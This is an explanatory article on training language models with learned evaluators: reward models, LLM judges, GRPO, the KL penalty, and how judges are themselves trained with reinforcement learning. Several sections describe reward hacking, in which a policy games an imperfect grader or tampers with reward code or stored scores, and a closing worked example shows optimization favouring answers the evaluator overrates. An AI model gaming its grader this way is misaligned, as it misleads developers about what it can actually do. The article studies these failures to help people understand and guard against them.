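# Training a Separate Model to Grade Language Model Outputs, and Why Such Systems Are Hard to Predict and Audit

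## What a learned evaluator is and how it is used in training

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces an output, a grader assigns that output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers apply this method to language models that have already learned to predict text, usually to make their answers more helpful or more often correct. The grader can be a learned evaluator, which is a separate model that developers have trained to grade the policy's outputs.

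Training shifts the policy toward outputs that the evaluator grades highly, so the evaluator's errors can turn into recurring behavior in the policy. People often treat three questions about an evaluator as one: whether it grades a fixed set of test outputs correctly, whether it still grades correctly after thousands of training steps have pushed a policy toward whatever it scores highly, and whether anyone can tell why it gave a particular grade. An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on the other two.

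### Why training needs an automatic grader

Reinforcement learning requires a very large number of grades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on video games and simulated robots, called it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supply the reward directly. The same problem arises with language models. In *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, each round of sampling produces 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, so 8,192 outputs need a grade before the next round can start. At one minute each, a person would need about 137 hours to grade a single round.

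DAPO avoids this by training on mathematics problems with known answers. It uses a verifiable reward, in which a fixed rule gives a response +1 if its final answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't. A language model rewrote some of the problems so that every answer would be a whole number, which a simple program can check without mistakes.

Most of what people ask a language model for has no answer key. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) categorizes the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of them and brainstorming another 11.2%. One sample prompt reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Most people could recognize a very bad response to that request, but no rule can compute which responses are good and which are bad.

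### The training loop

For the career request, the policy samples several responses, say eight lists of five ideas. Some are generic (take a holiday, find a hobby), some suggest talking to a manager about different work, and one recommends resigning tomorrow. The evaluator takes the request and each list as input and returns a grade for that list. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the lists with good grades and lowers the probability of the others. This cycle repeats with the updated policy and other requests for hundreds or thousands of steps.

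No person reads those eight lists. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. Developers trained the evaluator on these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Developers use human judgment to build the evaluator, which then substitutes for that judgment on outputs its labelers never saw.

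### Kinds of evaluator

A scalar reward model returns only a single number. Given the list that recommends resigning, it might return −1.3, with no indication of whether the score reflects the risky advice, the tone or the length.

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives grading instructions but has had no training for the task. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on learning from human feedback, reproduces a well-known set of such instructions. The model must compare two assistants' answers, briefly explain its choice, ignore the answers' order and length, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. Prompted judges have also supplied rewards in commercial products. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers who fine-tune models, describes a grader that returns a number and short reasoning steps (OpenAI is now phasing the feature out).

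Like a prompted judge, a generative judge writes text, usually a rationale followed by a verdict, but its developers have trained it specifically to grade. Usage varies, and Lambert calls both kinds "generative reward models". The distinction between prompted and trained judges matters because training changes what a judge's verdicts depend on and may change how its written reasons relate to them.

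Evaluators also differ in whether they grade outputs one at a time or in pairs. Pointwise grading scores a single output, for example giving a list of career ideas 7 out of 10. Pairwise grading picks the better of two. People tend to find comparison easier, and Christiano and colleagues chose it because their raters gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. But pairwise grading is awkward in a training loop, because the algorithm needs one number per output. Eight lists contain 28 possible pairs, so developers have to decide which pairs to compare and how to turn the wins into rewards. Scalar reward models avoid this by learning from pairs and then grading outputs one at a time.

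### Fitting a scalar reward model to human comparisons

Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small new layer that outputs one number. The training data are comparisons in which a contractor sees a request with two responses and marks the better one.

To connect the numbers with the choices, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

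P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives list A a score of 2 and list B a score of 1. From this difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person would choose A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one will beat the other.

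Training then penalizes bad predictions. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. In the second case, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores come to predict the choices fairly well.

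The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Developers set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted the scores so that the example answers written by contractors averaged zero.

The choices are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, which the researchers considered quite high for the task. To account for some of this noise, Christiano and colleagues assumed in their version of the formula that a rater has a 10% chance of answering at random, since people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. A reward model therefore learns roughly the average preferences of a particular group of raters, including their common oversights.

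### From grades to updates: GRPO

A reward is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, since a reward of 1 is ordinary if nearly every response to the request earns 1. Older methods trained another model, often as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *APR* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, called GRPO "the currently mainstream method".

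Suppose the evaluator accepts five of the eight career lists with a reward of 1 and rejects three with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.625. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is about 0.52. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the result is the output's advantage:

- accepted lists: (1 − 0.625) / 0.52 = about +0.72
- rejected lists: (0 − 0.625) / 0.52 = about −1.21

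(These figures use the sample standard deviation. Some papers, such as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), use the population version, which comes to 0.48 here and makes both advantages slightly larger.)

The advantage sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each output. The effect is stronger for each of the three rejected lists than for each of the five accepted ones because rejection was rarer. When the evaluator grades only the finished response, every word in it gets the same advantage. A useful suggestion and the filler sentence next to it both get +0.72, and the algorithm can only tell their effects apart over many samples in which one appears without the other. A rule called clipping limits how far a single update can change the probability of any one word.

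If all eight lists get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. In one experiment in *MR-IQA-2* (2026), on models that judge image quality, the rewards within the group were identical in 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%). The DAPO recipe discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

When an evaluator returns fine-grained scores, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between them. If the evaluator gave five lists 0.71 and three lists 0.70, the advantages would again be +0.72 and −1.21, the same as if it had accepted five and rejected three. So a trivial preference, maybe for a certain opening phrase, can affect an update as strongly as a real difference in quality if the group's scores don't otherwise differ. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so small differences in score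 produce small advantages.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reward hacking happens when the policy gains reward from the evaluator without the improvement that the reward was supposed to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits it into two cases. In reward gaming, the reward function gives high marks to bad behavior and the policy finds that behavior. In reward tampering, the policy interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the code or the stored score. Gaming is the more immediate concern when the evaluator only reads and grades text.

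Suppose the contractors who compared career advice usually chose the longer list, because the longer lists in their data tended to be more thoughtful. The reward model could learn to score length. It would look accurate on a test set of similar lists, where length and quality also go together. During training, the policy then drifts toward long, repetitive lists, and its rewards climb while the advice stays the same or gets worse. The policy doesn't need to intend this, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

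A policy that has hacked the grader looks successful on the reward curve alone, because the grader scores it highly. OpenAI's guide recommends also checking the policy with human experts, who will score such a policy poorly. This check requires some of the human labor that the evaluator was meant to save.

The most common safeguard inside the training loop is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. During training, they compare how likely the current policy and the copy are to produce each response, and subtract a penalty from the reward based on the difference. For example, if the policy has become 100 times more likely than the copy to write a certain list, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, so a penalty coefficient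 of 0.1 lowers the list's reward by 0.46. The evaluator has to score the list 0.46 higher to offset the penalty.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are most trustworthy. But the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so it holds back good changes along with bad ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found the penalty's effect similar to stopping training early.

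Some recent recipes, including DAPO and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty. The DAPO researchers argued that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Both recipes take their rewards from fixed rules, though, so they provide little evidence about whether training with a learned evaluator can omit the penalty too. For learned rewards, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the old justification that a policy maximizing the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

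### A short history

The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers also found that when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys. A year later, Leike and colleagues proposed a research program based on this approach, in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. The program assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a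 result is easier than producing it. They also wrote that reward gaming was possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

Researchers next applied the method to language models. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and people preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger trained without human feedback. InstructGPT extended the method to general requests in 2022. In 2023 researchers began to use prompted judges widely, first to compare chatbots and soon to produce training data in place of human raters. Developers then trained models specifically as judges, and from 2025 they were also training generative judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched a known label.

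## How an evaluator is trained with reinforcement learning

Developers who want a generative judge rarely have many well-reasoned judgments for it to copy, but they usually have labels, such as which of two responses a person preferred or what score an expert gave. Reinforcement learning can work from the labels alone. The judge being trained writes its own reasons and a verdict, and a simple program applies a fixed rule that rewards the judge if the verdict matches the label.

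### The procedure

In the career example, developers start with the request, two lists of ideas and a label that marks list A as better. The evaluator reads everything except the label and writes a judgment. It might compare how specific the ideas are, criticize the advice to resign tomorrow, and finish with "A". It writes several judgments of the same pair, say eight, which differ in their reasoning and sometimes in their verdict. A program extracts each verdict and compares it with the label. GRPO then makes the judgments whose verdict matches the label more likely and the others less likely.

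The update applies to the whole judgment, including the reasoning. Over thousands of pairs, ways of reasoning that tend to lead to the labeled verdict become more common, although nobody has marked the reasoning as good or bad.

A rule can check whether an evaluator's verdict matches a stored label, even when no rule can check the task being graded, such as giving the best career advice. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its training method on this, which lets developers train a judge of advice or fiction with the same algorithm they use for mathematics. The rule checks only agreement with the label, so if the label is wrong, it rewards the wrong verdict.

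Some developers add a stage before reinforcement learning because a model that rarely produces a usable judgment gives the algorithm little to reinforce. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and Zhou (2026) first used a small set of curated examples to teach their model the basic form of a judgment.

### Three reward rules

When the evaluator chooses between two outputs, its reward is usually 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the other. When it gives a score, developers could likewise reward only exact matches, but then a score that is slightly off would get the same reward as one that is far off.

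A simple alternative is to set the reward to 1 − |predicted score − true score|, with scores between 0 and 1. If an expert scored a proof 1 and the evaluator scores it 0.5, the reward is 0.5. The proof checker in DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs, uses this rule.

The squared-error rule is (M − (predicted − true)²) / M, where M is the largest possible squared error. On a scale from 1 to 5 the largest error is 4, so M is 16. If the true score is 5, a prediction of 4 earns 15/16, or about 0.94, and a prediction of 1 earns 0.

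The table compares the rules for an answer with a true score of 5 and four sampled scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1. The absolute-error rule uses scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the reward, followed by the GRPO advantage.

| Evaluator's score | Exact match | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (+1.50) | 1 (+0.87) | 1 (+0.59) |
| 4 (twice) | 0 (−0.50) | 0.75 (+0.29) | 0.94 (+0.46) |
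| 1 | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−1.44) | 0 (−1.50) |

Exact matching discourages a score of 4 as strongly as a score of 1. The squared-error rule encourages 4 almost as much as 5 and puts nearly all of its pressure on the large mistake. (Dividing by M keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but it doesn't affect these advantages, since GRPO rescales the rewards anyway.)

The choice of rule also affects how an evaluator handles uncertainty. Suppose 60% of raters give a certain kind of answer a 5, the other 40% give it a 1, and the evaluator can't tell which score a given answer will get. Under exact matching or absolute error, its best choice is 5. Under squared error, the best whole number is 3, which none of the raters gave. An evaluator trained with squared error therefore tends toward middling scores on divisive answers, and a reader who sees only the 3 can't distinguish a divisive answer from a mediocre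 one.

In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the squared-error reward in which the evaluator's prediction is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A model that gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4 predicts 4.4. They proved that the prediction with the lowest squared error also has the highest possible correlation with the true scores, which is how researchers usually measure such evaluators. When they started from the same model but rewarded exact matches, the correlation collapsed during training. With their squared-error reward, a 32-billion-parameter model's correlation with the true scores was 8.4 points higher than that of a version trained only to imitate examples.

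All of these rules require a program to find the verdict in the evaluator's text, so developers often penalize malformed output. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a judge trained to run computer code. A correct verdict earns 1 if the output follows the required format and the code runs without errors, and 0.1 otherwise. A wrong verdict always earns 0. Whitehouse and colleagues found that format penalties made little difference to J1, probably because their starting models already followed the format.

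### Where the labels come from

Experts can label work that most people can't assess, such as a long proof. Their time is expensive, so these datasets tend to be small and narrow, and a mistake shared by a few experts can affect all the labels.

Comparisons by crowd workers cover a much wider range of tasks, but an evaluator trained on them picks up the raters' inconsistencies and shared oversights, as a scalar reward model does.

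Errors in assembling the data can be just as serious. When Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) cleaned HelpSteer3-Preference, a widely used set of human comparisons, for *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, they found that about 35% of the rows were exact duplicates. Of the roughly 1,553 validation examples that remained, about 918 also appeared in the training data, so a judge could do well on validation partly by remembering the answers.

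A stronger model can label data much more cheaply, but it passes on its own mistakes and biases. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that older models such as ChatGPT had written many of the judgments in public datasets. They had a newer model redo the older judgments and kept only the new ones whose verdicts agreed with human labels. This filter removes wrong verdicts but keeps judgments that reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

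Developers can also build pairs so that they know in advance which response is better. For a mathematics problem, they sample several solutions and pair one that reaches the known answer with one that doesn't. Here too, they label a flawed solution as the better one if it happens to reach the right answer.

For requests without a known answer, developers can have a model alter the request and respond to the altered version. "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" might become "List five ideas for how to start a second career". The new response is paired with a response to the original request and labeled the worse of the two. It may be well written and even useful, and its main fault is that it answers a different question. An evaluator trained on many such pairs could become good at spotting irrelevant answers without learning to tell good advice from bad when both are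 on topic. Labeling the pairs this way also assumes that the response to the altered request is always worse, which nobody has checked.

### J1

J1 relies entirely on pairs created in these two ways. Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta corrupted 17,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sampled wrong solutions to 5,000 competition problems from MATH. Every training example consists of a request, two responses and a label, so the same reward rule works for both kinds. No person had to compare any responses.

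Pairwise judges often have position bias, meaning their verdict depends on which response comes first. To counter it, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and gave a reward of 1 only if the judge chose correctly both times. A judge that always picks the first response would get a reward half the time if each verdict were scored separately, but never under this rule.

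They also trained a pointwise version, which scores each response separately from 0 to 10. The pairs contain no true scores, so the judge gets a reward of 1 if it scores the better response higher. Position bias can't arise because the judge never sees both responses at once. However, ties are more common because the judge can give both responses the same score.

The first J1 models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) and started from Meta's Llama models. The table shows their accuracy in percent before and after training, alongside that of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a model gets credit only if it judges a pair of responses correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25% on those two and 50% on the others.

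| Test set | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

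Most of the gains are large, but the 70B model gained only 0.4 points on PPE Preference, which consists of real people's choices between chatbot answers. It gained 7.2 points on PPE Correctness, which consists of responses to questions with known answers. DeepSeek-R1 reached just 68% on PPE Preference, so disagreement among people may keep every judge's score low. Still, the 70B model improved least on the kind of judgment for which developers most need a learned evaluator.

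Whitehouse and colleagues could also separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the data, because an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, had trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimization. That method learns from a fixed set of good and bad judgments instead of sampling new ones throughout training. J1 beat EvalPlanner on PPE overall by 5.7 points at 8B but by only 1.7 at 70B, and the 70B EvalPlanner scored slightly higher on RewardBench.

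The ICLR 2026 version of *J1* adds a 32B model trained on pairwise and pointwise grading together. This model scored 93.6% on RewardBench and beat both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 on three of five benchmarks. Of the judges trained on only one format, the pairwise judge was more accurate when it saw each pair in one random order, while the pointwise judge did better when a verdict had to hold in both orders. The jointly trained judge beat both of them on both measures.

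Other changes to the recipe mattered less. The 8B pairwise judge averaged 61.8% over five benchmarks when it was rewarded only for correct verdicts. The average fell to 61.0% with an extra reward for correct format and to 60.4% with a negative reward for wrong verdicts. The judge averaged 62.1% with a prompt that told it to plan its evaluation first. These differences are hard to interpret because some of the benchmarks are small. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs, so chance alone could easily move a score by three or four points. A majority vote over 32 judgments improved accuracy on PPE by 1.5 points at 8B and 0.8 at 70B.

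During training, J1's judgments came to include lists of criteria, reference answers and second checks. In one example, the judge compared two responses to a problem about finding the total of the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. It first worked out the answer itself (each number appears in five subsets and the numbers add up to 21, so the total is 105), then accepted the response that reached 105 and pointed to an addition mistake in the other. The reward does not check this reasoning, and a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

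### What other recipes change

*RM-R1* (2025) adds a distillation stage before reinforcement learning, in which the judge learns to imitate high-quality synthetic judgments. The resulting models beat larger ones by up to 4.9% on average. Scores also depend on the starting model. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, a 7B version of RM-R1 scored 62.9% on PPE Correctness when built on an ordinary chat model and 66.9% when built on a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

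*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek's generative reward model, a judge that writes its own grading principles for each request and then critiques the responses by them. The judge can repeat this many times with different principles and combine the scores by vote, and another model, called a meta reward model, improves on plain voting. The 27B judge scored 62.2% overall on the PPE benchmark from one sample and 65.2% with 32 samples and the meta reward model.

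DeepSeek trained a scalar reward model of the same size on the same number of pairs, and it scored 67.5% without writing anything. On RewardBench the order reversed, and the generative model scored 86.1% to the scalar model's 81.7%. Written reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate evaluator, even though it takes much more computation per grade.

*J4R* changes GRPO itself to address position bias. Suppose a judge always picks the first response. All eight samples get a reward of 1 when the better response comes first, and all eight get 0 when it comes second. If GRPO treats the two orders as separate groups, every advantage is zero, so training does nothing to correct the bias. J1's stricter reward doesn't help in this extreme case, since all sixteen judgments would get 0. J4R's algorithm, Equivalent Initial State GRPO, treats the two orders as equivalent starting points and compares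 all sixteen samples in one group. Their mean reward is 0.5, so the update can reinforce the correct verdicts and discourage the wrong ones. The resulting 7B judge outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7% and the next best small judge by 9%.

TIR-Judge lets the evaluator write and run short programs while it judges. One test request asks for a letter written entirely in capitals that contains at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge counted with a program, found 58 in one response and 60 in the other, and chose the first because the second contained lowercase letters. The same model without this training tried to count in prose, got 23 and 20, and chose the response with 20, giving as one reason that it had more Os.

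Before training, access to code barely helped the 8B model, which scored 65.5% on PPE Correctness without code and 65.7% with it. After reinforcement learning, it scored 75.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came on tasks where a program can help. Accuracy rose 22.4 points on checkable instructions like the one about capitals and 13.8 on mathematics, but only 1.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues trained judges on the same data without code, and these did slightly better on chat and safety than the judges with code.

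Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of training the judge. One version first imitated judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, alternated between reinforcement learning and imitating its own correct judgments, and did about as well or better on most of the benchmarks. At least with this method, developers could train a judge without a stronger model's judgments and so avoid copying its errors.

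The table lists pairwise accuracy on PPE Correctness for several of these judges.

| Judge | Pairs used for training | PPE Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 22,000 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek's generative reward model, 27B | 237,000 | 59.8 |
| RM-R1 7B | 73,000 | 66.9 |
| J1 70B | 22,000 | 72.9 |
| RM-R1 32B | 73,000 | 75.6 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 26,000 | 75.7 |

This is a poor ranking of the recipes because the judges started from different models. J1 8B began at 54.7% and gained 4.5 points, while TIR-Judge-Zero 8B began at 65.5% and gained 10.2. Rankings also depend on the test. The 7B RM-R1 model scored 80.1% on RewardBench in Xu and colleagues' tests, but only 46.4% on RewardBench 2 in Hong and colleagues' tests.

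### What a reward for the verdict leaves out

People who compare two responses for a dataset often write a sentence or two explaining their choice. A reward that checks only the verdict doesn't use these explanations, and it gives every word of the evaluator's judgment the same credit. Hong and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Amazon and UC San Diego argued in September 2026 that this is a particular problem for subjective tasks.

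Judging can be divided into choosing the criteria and applying them. In mathematics the criterion is obvious, so training mostly has to improve how carefully the judge applies it. For creative writing, the judge has to decide whether originality or accuracy matters more, and if it chooses the wrong criterion, it can reach the wrong verdict even when it applies that criterion flawlessly. The reward then lowers the probability of the whole judgment without indicating that the mistake was in the choice of criterion.

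The proposed remedy, self-distillation, uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given the request and the two responses, and writes a judgment. The teacher is also given the human explanation. At each position in the student's judgment, training compares their probabilities for the next word and moves the student's toward the teacher's. The student therefore gets separate guidance for each word, including the words that name the criteria. Those words made up 0.4% of the text but accounted for 11.1% of the total difference between student and teacher.

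Hong and colleagues then found that some of this guidance was better left out. In one story-writing example, the student put a probability of 0.83 on "originality" as the next criterion. The teacher, which saw a human explanation stressing facts that a reader could verify, spread its probability over several alternatives related to accuracy. In another example, an explanation containing the words "correctly includes" led the teacher to put 0.97 on "correctness". The researchers suspected that explanations like the second teach the judge to memorize a particular word, while those like the first keep several relevant criteria available. So for each judgment they measured how much the explanation reduced the model's uncertainty at every position, discarded the 70% of positions with the largest reductions, and trained on the rest.

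They compared this method with training that rewarded only the verdict, using Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 30B judge.

| Test | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation | With 70% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
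| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

The results broadly fit the argument, with gains on chat and factuality and losses on RewardBench 2 mathematics. But at this size, self-distillation alone didn't improve the overall average, and the whole advantage came from discarding positions. Five other ways of discarding 70% of the positions scored between 78.6% and 79.7%, so the method of selection seems to matter. Judges trained on the selected positions used a wider range of criteria than those trained on all of them, which is consistent with the memorization account but doesn't establish it.

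The method also depends on the quality of the explanations, and a comment such as "A is better overall" gives the teacher almost no useful information. To test the method's practical value, Hong and colleagues had each judge pick the best of eight creative-writing responses through a knockout tournament. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, preferred the new judge's winners to reference answers 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained with Dr. GRPO. They chose the tournament because training a policy against each judge would have required several full reinforcement learning runs, so they did not test the judges on a policy that was adapting to their grades.

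## What an evaluator shares with a reward model, and what theory says follows

Test sets and tournaments do not show how a judge's grades affect a policy that adapts to them. Mathematics can answer part of that question before anyone runs an experiment. Any judge whose grades are used to train a policy defines a reward function, so most of what theorists have proved about reward functions applies to it.

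### The reward function inside a judge

Suppose a generative judge scores one list of career ideas several times. It gives the list a 7 with probability 0.6, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.1. Its expected score is

r(x, y) = sum over all scores s of s × P(the judge gives s to output y for request x)

which comes to 7.0 here. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, each update is proportional to the reward. Averaged over many samples, this judge therefore moves the policy in the same direction as a scalar reward model that returns 7.0 every time. If the judge only accepts or rejects, r is the probability that it accepts.

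The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models fitted to human comparisons, AI judges and fixed-rule checkers in the same way. Each assigns a number to a request and an output, and each is an imperfect substitute for what people want.

The equivalence is exact for expected reward but only approximate for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The judge's randomness adds to that standard deviation, so if two judges have the same expected scores, the noisier one produces weaker systematic updates.

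A pairwise judge's comparisons must also be converted into rewards. In a baseline that *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tests, the judge compares every pair of responses to the same request, and each response's reward is its share of wins. A list's reward therefore depends on the other seven lists in its group. As the policy improves, the same list wins less often, so the reward function changes along with the policy.

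The average win rate can't change, however. Comparing every pair of eight lists takes 28 comparisons, and if each comparison has one winner, the average list wins exactly half of its seven. The average reward therefore stays at 0.5, so developers can't use it to tell whether the policy is getting better, getting worse or learning to exploit the judge.

A pairwise judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no fixed set of scores can reproduce. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), GRPO turns such rewards into a game between responses and settles at the game's equilibrium instead of the target distribution, even when the optimization works perfectly. The equilibrium offers some protection, because the judge wouldn't on average prefer any alternative to what the policy already does, but the judge's preferences may not match people's.

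### Where the resemblance ends

A scalar reward model gives the same text the same score every time, while a generative judge usually samples its grade. In the example above, the standard deviation of a single grade is about 1.1 points, so single grades will often put two lists in the wrong order when their expected scores differ by half a point. Averaging 16 independent grades per list would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.27 but take 16 times as much compute.

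Using a judge already takes a lot of computation. A scalar reward model needs one pass through its network per output, but a judge generates its reasons word by word. DAPO uses rounds of 8,192 outputs, so judgments of 500 words each would add up to about 4 million words per round. Comparing all pairs within its groups of 16 would take 61,440 judgments per round, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

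A judge's reward function also depends on its grading instructions. Adding an instruction to favor concise advice changes the reward function without any retraining. This makes some mistakes easy to fix, but reconstructing an old grade requires the exact instructions and sampling settings as well as the model.

The most visible difference between an evaluator and a reward model is that the evaluator writes reasons for its grade. The policy's update uses only the grade, but the reasons may help a person find out why the evaluator gave it, if they reflect what determined the grade.

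Finally, the judge's own training affects how it grades. J1's judgments, for example, often included a reference answer. If a judge first works out its own answer and gets it wrong, it could prefer a response that repeats the mistake to a correct one. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy trained by an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots and can learn to tailor its responses to the judge's preferences.

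These differences affect which outputs a judge overrates and how easily people can find them, but not what happens once a policy optimizes the judge's scores.

### Why rare errors matter

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize the expected score minus b times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple formula:

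p(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here start(y) is the probability of output y before training, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy q, the objective can take the form

b × log Z − b × KL(q, p)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q and p are identical, so p is the unique best policy. The result is much older than language models. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, physicists know p as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived related results in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered them.

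The formula multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a request has three kinds of answer. Sound answers have a starting probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.7, and poor answers have a starting probability of 0.499 and a score of 0.2. The remaining 0.001 is worthless answers that the evaluator scores 1.0, perhaps because they contain a phrase that happened to get high labels in its training data. The first two scores are correct, but the worthless answers deserve 0.

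| Penalty b | Sound | Poor | Worthless | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 91.7% | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 55.3% | under 0.1% | 44.7% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.03 | 2.2% | under 0.1% | 97.8% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A moderate penalty gives a much better policy than no training. As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, but the true value eventually falls below its level before training. Experimenters have measured similar curves with real evaluators.

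This evaluator would look excellent on a test set. It correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs drawn from the starting policy in which the two answers are of different kinds. A test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no worthless answer.

An evaluator's largest errors can matter more than its most common ones, because the size of the overrating enters the calculation directly, while the starting probability of a worthless answer enters through its logarithm. Worthless answers overtake sound ones at a penalty of about 0.048. If they were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, they would still overtake at about 0.023. If they kept their original frequency but the evaluator gave them 0.8 instead of 1.0, so that they beat sound answers by 0.1 instead of 0.3, the crossover would drop to 0.016.

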